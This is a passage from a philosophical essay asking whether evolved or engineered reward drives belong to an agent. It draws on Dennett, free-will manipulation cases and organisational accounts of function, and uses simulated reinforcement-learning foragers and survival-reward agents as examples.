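Anyone who thinks that artefacts have only derived purposes must accept that this robot's purposes derive from yours, however sophisticated it becomes. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described living bodies as "survival machines" for genes, and Dennett argues that we stand in the same relation to our genes as the robot does to you. He concludes, in passages quoted in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (Nanay, 2006), that human intentionality derives from that of our "selfish" genes, and that there is no more original kind.

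Many philosophers dismissed this as too radical. Dennett replied in *Postscript, 1994* that nobody disputes the underlying biology, in which the process that designed our bodies tracks the "interests" of genes first. A drive that serves genes can harm its bearer. For example, the reward that Abrantes and colleagues wrote to imitate natural selection led old agents to let younger relatives kill them.

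Someone who accepts Searle's distinction can answer that genes don't want anything, so they have no purposes to pass on. The robot's purposes come from a person who wanted to see the future, but that person's purposes trace back to molecules that became common because of their effects.

Dennett responds that nobody has purposes of the deeper kind this answer requires. He and Haugeland compare people to a drinks machine that accepts US quarters. Someone ships the machine to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, which are made from the same metal blanks. The machine enters the same internal state for either coin, but accepting a quarter-balboa was a mistake in the US and is correct in Panama, at least if the new owner chose the machine for this ability. Nothing inside the machine determines what its state means. Dennett believes the same is true of human thoughts, while Searle and others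 believe there is always a further fact about what a person means.

Nanay objects to Dennett's comparison without defending Searle. If somebody designs a corkscrew to open bottles, that is enough to explain its function. But selection can explain the function of your heart only if your heart is the same type of thing as the ancestral hearts that selection favoured. We can't identify hearts by their shape, because fish and mammal hearts differ in shape and some hearts are malformed. Shared descent isn't enough either, since an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg are related but different types of limb. Identifying hearts by their function would assume what we are trying to explain.

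This objection is weaker for simulated agents. A food weight is in the same place in every agent's genome and always multiplies the number of meals eaten, so we can recognise copies of it without knowing what it is for.

Nanay also raises Elliott Sober's argument that selection only removes individuals. If you have a useful trait, it is because a mutation produced it and your mother passed it on, not because your uncle died young for lack of it. Neander replies that selection over many generations can help explain an individual's traits. Kanagawa and Doya's food weights show how this might work, because selection repeatedly made higher weights common and so gave later mutations a higher starting point.

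Dennett's comparison therefore works fairly well for simulated agents, except that an engineer intends a drive to do something, while selection by birth and death has no intentions. The argument that only engineered drives are borrowed depends on this difference affecting whose drive it is.

### Manipulated people

Philosophers have studied implanted motives mostly in debates about free will. Compatibilists believe that people can act freely and responsibly even if the past and the laws of nature determine everything they do. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, survey the stories that critics use against this view. In a well-known series by Derk Pereboom, Professor Plum reasons selfishly and kills somebody called White, but his selfishness has a different source each time:

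1. Neuroscientists press a button that makes him reason selfishly just before he decides.
2. Manipulators program him in advance to behave as they intend.
3. He grows up in a selfish society that gives him the same tendencies.
4. He develops them in an ordinary deterministic world without any manipulators.

Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in case 1 and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in case 4 either, and that compatibilism is false. Michael McKenna starts from case 4 instead. He argues that an open-minded person should be undecided about case 4 and so, by the same comparisons, should be undecided about case 1.

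An agent with a hand-written reward resembles Plum in case 2, while an agent whose reward evolved through births and deaths resembles him in case 4. Pereboom and McKenna draw different conclusions, but both assume that the two cases don't differ in any relevant way, so neither argument can support calling the engineered drive borrowed and the evolved drive the agent's own.

A motive can be someone's own even if we wouldn't hold them responsible for acting on it, as with a toddler's wish for a biscuit. But John Martin Fischer has suggested that our reactions to these stories are really about whether the victim is autonomous, which is closer to the question of whose motives they are.

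Alfred Mele's zygote argument matches the case of the two agents with identical weights even better. A goddess, Diana, knows the laws of nature and the exact state of a deterministic universe. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she creates a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring it about. If an identical zygote had formed in the same circumstances without anyone planning it, the man who grew from it would have the same desires as Ernie and make the same choices for the same reasons. So if Ernie's desires are borrowed and the other man's are not, it must be because of how Ernie's zygote came about.

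In *The Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer (2011) holds that the distant intentions of whoever created Ernie are irrelevant to his responsibility as an adult. Other philosophers think the manipulator's role is what matters. De Marco and Cyr make this harder to believe with a case in which a kind woman called Natalie wakes up with murderous values because a strange electromagnetic storm passed over her house while she slept. Nobody manipulated Natalie, so if we excuse her, it must be for some other reason.

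Mickelson (2015), in *The Zygote Argument Is Invalid*, develops a version of the argument in which Ernie lacks free will because of luck, since he did not create himself in the way that freedom requires. Neither did the man without a designer or any evolved agent, so if owning a drive requires having made oneself, nobody owns any drives.

Simulations can also put someone like Diana behind an evolved drive. Suppose a researcher runs Kanagawa and Doya's predator world once and fearful prey evolve. The researcher likes the result and runs the world again with the same random seed to get fearful prey again. If the program is fully repeatable, every birth, death and mutation will be the same. The researcher foresaw and intended the prey's fear in the second run, but it would be strange to conclude that the fear was the prey's own only in the first.

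Most engineers know much less than a researcher who reruns an evolutionary experiment. They cannot predict everything an agent will learn from the reward they choose, so they resemble Diana less than that researcher does.

### History or endorsement?

A defender of the argument could say that ownership depends on how a person came to have a motive, even if it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Mele argues that history matters by comparing two killers. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when young but had mixed feelings about it, so he trained himself to be wholehearted. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's while she slept. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, finds that the desire fits all her other values, and acts on it. Many people hold Chuck responsible but not Sally, although their values are now alike.

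One explanation is that Chuck's own judgement helped to form his values, whereas the psychologists bypassed Sally's. But De Marco and Cyr point out that this doesn't distinguish Ernie from anybody else, because Diana finished her work before Ernie had any capacities to bypass. Similarly, an engineer who sets an agent's food weight before its first step doesn't bypass the agent's judgement, and neither does a parent that passes a food weight on to its offspring.

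This view of history would apply more naturally to a change made halfway through life. If an engineer reversed the food weight of an agent that could reflect on its drives and had foraged for years, the new weight might not be the agent's own. It would make no difference whether the old weight had evolved or an engineer had written it.

Harry Frankfurt holds that how freely people act depends on their state of mind when they act, and in particular on whether they endorse the desire that moves them. In a passage that De Marco and Cyr quote, he denies that it depends on the origin of the conditions that lead them to choose. On his view, if a smoker is content with craving a cigarette, the craving is their own in a way that it isn't for a smoker who wishes to be rid of it.

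This implies that Sally acts as freely as Chuck once her values have changed, which many people find hard to accept. Philosophers who agree with Frankfurt point to real changes that are almost as abrupt. Some new parents and religious converts report that their values changed radically in ways they didn't foresee or control, and we usually treat the new values as theirs. McKenna adds that Sally can be responsible for the killing even if she, unlike Chuck, is not responsible for her character.

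Frankfurt's endorsement test gives the same result for the two agents with identical weights, because they would reach the same conclusions if they could reflect on their drives. The test can also count an engineered drive as more an agent's own than an evolved one. Suppose Dennett's robot became able to assess its goals and approved of guarding its sleeper. The drive to guard would then be the robot's own, although somebody installed it for their own benefit. An evolved craving for sugar would be less a person's own if they rejected it.

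Most agents in this research can't endorse anything. Kanagawa and Doya's foragers have weights for food and movement, but they can't represent or evaluate those weights. Frankfurt called creatures that have desires but no attitudes towards those desires "wantons", and included animals and small children. The language models that Li and colleagues trained can write that they approve of their goals, but training also shapes what they write, so these statements are weak evidence of endorsement.

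Even if an agent can't endorse its drives, they can still be its own in the way a dog's hunger is. The hunger is part of how that dog works and moves only that dog. An engineered food weight is as much its agent's own in this sense as an evolved one. The engineer's intentions matter more for deciding who should answer for the results. If an engineered drive causes harm, we can ask the engineer to justify it, but nobody decided that Kanagawa and Doya's prey should fear predators.

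## Does a drive have to keep its bearer in existence?

A dog's hunger also keeps the dog alive. This suggests another test of ownership: a drive is an agent's own if acting on it helps to sustain that agent, whatever produced the drive. By this test, a robot vacuum cleaner's drive to recharge would be more its own than its reward for collecting dust, even if the same engineer installed both, because the robot stops working without charge but can run well in a dirty house. The test draws on work by philosophers and artificial-life researchers who try to explain goals by how living things stay alive.

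### Metabolism and need

Unlike a stone, which lasts until something destroys it, a living cell lasts only because it takes in matter and energy to rebuild its parts, which constantly break down. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that purposes begin with this need to rebuild. In his view, an organism has to act to keep existing, and it can fail, so continuing to exist is a goal that comes with being an organism.

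Jonas also contrasted organisms with artefacts in a 1968 essay. An artefact remains the same thing over time because people remember it and treat it as the same. An organism's identity, he wrote, is "owned by, not loaned to" the organism. On this view, Dennett's robot could have a purpose of its own despite its sleeping owner, but only if it had to work to keep existing.

Ezequiel Di Paolo applied Jonas's idea to robots in *Organismically-Inspired Robotics* (2003). A robot that steers towards a light has a goal in the sense that an observer can say whether it succeeds. But nothing happens to the robot if it misses, so it has nothing at stake. Better connections between its sensors and wheels, whether designed or evolved, would make it better at reaching the light without making the light matter to it.

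### What it takes to be an agent

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, turned this line of thought into a definition. They argue that a system is an agent only if it meets three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings, so the boundary doesn't depend on an observer.
- **Asymmetry.** The system adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings, in a way that the surroundings typically don't. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in much the same way, but only the diver brought the fall about.
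- **Normativity.** The system makes these adjustments according to norms that arise from its own organisation, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. Parkinson's tremors come from the person who has them, but they aren't actions because they don't follow any of that person's norms. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets one of the kitten's norms, but the cat does the regulating.

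The bacterium's norms come from the way its parts depend on one another. The bacterium is a network of chemical processes, each of which helps keep others going and would run down without the others. Di Paolo calls this permanent fragility "precariousness". Because of it, some conditions are good or bad for the bacterium regardless of what anyone wants from it.

Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system that only meets standards imposed from outside, such as a fixed score to optimise, is not a model of agency. An agent has to benefit or suffer from what it does in a way that affects whether it can carry on. They also say that a subsystem that applies a fixed norm, whatever state the rest of the agent is in, acts on the agent like an outside constraint. Strictly applied, this would count against evolved rewards as much as engineered ones. Kanagawa and Doya's foragers inherit their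 reward weights, but the weights stay fixed for life, so they would still be outside constraints.

### Function without ancestors

If present activity can explain norms, it might also explain what a trait is for. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, propose that a trait has a function if

1. it helps to maintain the organisation of some system,
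2. that organisation produces and maintains the trait, and
3. the system has several distinct parts, which contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the living body keeps the heart in repair. The heart therefore persists because it pumps, which satisfies Wright's formula through events within one lifetime instead of through the heart's ancestry. Swampman's heart would be for pumping as soon as it had helped to keep Swampman alive. Similarly, the food weights of two identical agents would have the same function even if one agent had evolved and an engineer had built the other.

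Mossio and colleagues mainly object that a trait's selected function doesn't show what the trait contributes now. They expect their own theory to assign the same function in most cases, since whatever a trait does to sustain an organism today is probably what selection favoured. The two theories differ when a trait has stopped helping. It keeps its selected function, whereas Mossio and colleagues would say that it used to have a function.

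They can still make sense of malfunction, but only by comparing a system with others of its kind. A heart that can't pump is defective because animals of that kind stay alive by having hearts that pump. This works less well for a new robot that is the only one of its kind.

The second condition separates functions from things that are merely useful. Oxygen helps keep an animal alive, but the animal doesn't produce it, so oxygen is useful without being a functional part of the animal. A simulated forager's food weight seems closer to oxygen than to a heart, because the forager's eating can save the weight from deletion but nothing the forager does produces or repairs it. The forager's policy is a better candidate for a functional part, because the forager's experience builds the policy and the policy helps the forager eat.

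### Why evolution alone doesn't explain agency

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. They start from other researchers' complaint that the field can describe environments in detail but has no agreed account of what an agent is. Evolution looks like a promising source for such an account because it seems to explain where an organism's rewards come from.

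Hamidi and Deacon think natural selection can't explain what makes something able to keep itself going and reproduce, because it works on things that already do both. They also argue that a strand of DNA carries instructions only if some system reads it, so a theory of life that starts with self-copying molecules leaves that system unexplained. They favour theories in which metabolism came first.

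They conclude that if a reward originates in evolution or in bodily regulation, an account of the agent must start from a body that uses energy to hold off its own decay. They consider this first step necessary but not enough to explain human agency.

Artificial life supports Hamidi and Deacon's conclusion but complicates their argument. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulated world, the program copies the weights whenever a forager has a child, and selection follows even though no forager has anything like a metabolism. Selection therefore requires that things be copied, even if they don't maintain themselves. This makes it easier to see how a drive could evolve in something that isn't an agent by Hamidi and Deacon's standard.

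Under their argument, selection can still explain much about organisms that already maintain themselves, such as why they like sugar and fear snakes.

### Origin and stake

Here, an agent has something at stake if its own failure can end its existence. Whether an agent has something at stake is a separate question from where its drives came from.

| | Failure can end the agent | Failure has no further effect |
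|---|---|---|
| **Selection found the reward** | Kanagawa and Doya's foragers, which are likely to die if they don't eat | Singh and colleagues' agents in the boxes world, which live for a fixed number of steps however hungry they are |
| **A person wrote the reward** | Yoshida's agent, which is likely to die if its battery is too low or too high | A Pong player that gets a reward for each point it scores |

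The agent in the lower left comes from Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*. Yoshida wanted a reward that followed from the aim of staying alive, instead of one that a designer hoped would lead to survival. The reward at each step is the logarithm of the agent's chance of surviving that step:

$$r_t = \log P(\text{alive at } t+1)$$

The sum of the logarithms of several chances is the logarithm of their product. If an agent has a 90% chance of surviving each of three steps, its chance of surviving all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, and its total reward is the logarithm of that chance.

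The agent lived in a grid of nine squares with one item of food and one of poison. Its battery level $E$ fell by 1 at each step and rose by 5 when it ate food. Its chance of surviving a step was

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(E-60)^2}{1000}\right)$$

and poison halved that chance. At a level of 60, the agent was certain to survive and its reward was 0. At 40, its chance was 67% and its reward was −0.4. The reward was never positive, even for eating, and the agent wasn't told which item was food. It still learned to keep its battery near 60, and it lived much longer than an agent that acted at random, which typically lasted no more than about 25 steps.

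Yoshida suggests that evolution could also give an agent this survival probability. The same reward could therefore appear in either row of the table without changing what the agent had at stake.

Yoshida's agent had less to lose by dying than Kanagawa and Doya's foragers did. It went through thousands of lives in training and began each new one with everything it had learned. When a forager died, the program deleted its policy and reward weights. If the learner is the agent, then death ended the agent's existence only in Kanagawa and Doya's experiment.

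Even when an agent has something at stake, a drive passes the test only if acting on it helps keep the agent in existence. In Kanagawa and Doya's foragers, the evolved liking for food would pass, but the evolved liking for poison would not. The same would be true if an engineer gave Yoshida's agent these two likings.

The view therefore gives evolved drives no special status. Still, selection by birth and death works only if agents die, whereas an engineer who wants a good Pong player has no reason to let it die. Evolved drives may therefore be more likely to occur in agents with something at stake, but this isn't guaranteed.

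### Deleted by a rule

It is doubtful whether even the foragers have anything at stake. A forager consists of numbers that would stay in a computer's memory indefinitely if nothing removed them, whereas an organism falls apart unless it does something. A forager dies when the program compares a random number with the forager's current risk of death and deletes it. Kanagawa and Doya could have made all the foragers immortal by changing one line of code, without altering any of the foragers.

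Yoshida's survival formula shows how arbitrary such a rule can be. An agent with a full battery has only a 20% chance of surviving the next step because Yoshida centred the curve on 60, even though a full battery does not damage the agent.

A defender can reply that a pattern inside a program may still depend on its own activity. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition requires processes that keep one another going, which could be patterns of activity in a brain, loops between sensing and moving, or social habits, as well as chemical reactions.

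In the Game of Life, a grid world invented by the mathematician John Conway, each cell turns on or off depending on how many of its neighbours are on. A simple example of a pattern that keeps itself going there is the "glider", a group of five live cells that passes through four shapes, each producing the next, and ends up one square further along a diagonal. No rule is specific to gliders, and nothing deletes them. If you switch off one of its cells, the glider usually disappears because the remaining cells no longer produce the next shape.

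This reply shows that programs could contain things that maintain themselves, but not that the foragers do. A forager's food weight and policy don't maintain each other as the glider's cells do. Eating affects a forager's survival only through a rule specifically about foragers, whereas no law of physics is specifically about bacteria. The glider, however, isn't an agent, since it can't adjust its behaviour to avoid a threat. A convincing case would need a pattern that both produces itself and regulates its behaviour to survive.

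Hamidi and Deacon would probably reject such a pattern too, because they require a physical body that resists decay. A simulated agent does none of the work of powering its computer. Defenders of the view therefore disagree about whether software could ever pass the test.

Real robots fall somewhere between simulated agents and animals. A Cyber Rodent that fails to capture battery packs will eventually stop moving, without a programmed rule to make it stop. But it needs charge only to work, not to exist. The robot stays intact, and someone can recharge it a year later and set it going again, whereas food can't revive an animal that has starved to death.

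### The candle flame

A candle flame maintains itself in a way that a robot doesn't. Its heat vaporises more wax and keeps the temperature high enough for burning, while the rising air draws in oxygen and carries away waste. Without these processes, the flame would go out. Yet nobody thinks that a flame wants wax, so self-maintenance can't be enough for a drive.

Mossio and colleagues accept that the flame maintains itself but deny that its parts have functions. In a cell, the membrane controls which substances get in and out, and DNA serves as a template for proteins, so we can distinguish what each contributes. In a flame, many different molecules combine to produce a single structure, the flame, which does all the maintaining. Mossio and colleagues therefore require a system to have distinct parts.

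In *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) later built this requirement into the kind of circular organisation that functions need. That organisation now consists of several structures that depend on one another, so a flame doesn't have it.

This answer depends on how we describe the flame. We could count the pool of melted wax, the hot zone and the current of rising air as three structures, each helping to maintain the others. Mossio and colleagues would then have to explain why these don't count as distinct parts. If the number of parts depends on who describes them, functions would depend on an observer after all.

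Barandiaran and colleagues have a better answer for drives, because they also require an agent to regulate how it interacts with its surroundings. A bacterium that is short of sugar changes how often it turns, and so tends to move to where there is more, whereas a flame that is short of wax just shrinks. Having a function is a separate matter from having a drive, since a heart has a function but no drive to pump.

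### Drives that don't protect the body

Many drives have little to do with survival. Someone who loves chess won't live longer by playing it, but the love of chess still seems to be their own.

Barandiaran and colleagues answer that habits, like bodies, can maintain themselves. A habit lasts through practice and fades without it, and a person's habits can support one another. Playing chess might sustain a way of life even if it does nothing for the player's body. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, considers whether habits could have an identity of their own beyond that of the organism. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, develop a related account in which behaviour goes wrong when an agent's goals and ways of acting don't fit together. They present it as a way to explain purposes without appealing to evolutionary selection.

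This makes the view more plausible for people, but also much more permissive. A smoking habit also keeps itself going, even though it damages the smoker's body. If sustaining a habit is enough to make a drive a person's own, then an addiction is as much their own as hunger is.

Parental sacrifice is harder to explain, because it can destroy the body and all its habits together. In many species of octopus, the mother guards her eggs without eating and dies at about the time they hatch. Her drive to guard them seems as much her own as any other drive. The same problem arises in Abrantes and colleagues' simulation, where old agents let younger relatives kill them.

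Mossio and colleagues discussed reproduction, which raises the difficulty in a milder form, since an animal's reproductive organs don't help keep that animal alive. Their first suggestion was that organisms are parts of larger systems, such as ecosystems, which also maintain themselves, and that reproduction has its function within the larger system. They admitted that nobody had worked out a theory of such systems. The philosopher Craig Delancey had already objected to a similar idea, arguing that a species has no clear boundary or stable form.

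Saborido and colleagues offer a different solution. They think an organism remains the same system, even though its matter and shape change throughout life, because each stage passes its organisation to the next through a material connection. A parent also passes its organisation to its offspring this way, since the offspring grows from part of the parent's body. The two can therefore count as a single organisation that outlasts either of them and maintains itself partly through reproduction.

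They don't discuss sacrifice, but the octopus fits their account well. By guarding her eggs, she helps maintain an organisation that includes both her and her young.

However, the drive then sustains the family line rather than the octopus, so it is less clear why the drive should count as hers. The account also does not easily cover people who die to save someone else's child. We could include that child by tracing the material connection back to a common ancestor, but all known life probably shares one. If the organisation can be that large, almost any drive that helps any living thing will pass the test.

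The solution doesn't transfer easily to simulations either. Saborido and colleagues stress that reproduction passes on matter as well as form, whereas a simulated forager's child gets copied numbers, and the energy it receives from its parent is also just a number.

A defender could instead weaken the test, so that a drive is an agent's own if the agent has something at stake, whether or not the drive protects it. The octopus would pass because she can die. So would a forager that likes poison, if foragers have anything at stake. But the test would then only help decide which things are agents, and could no longer separate an agent's own drives from ones that somebody had installed in it.
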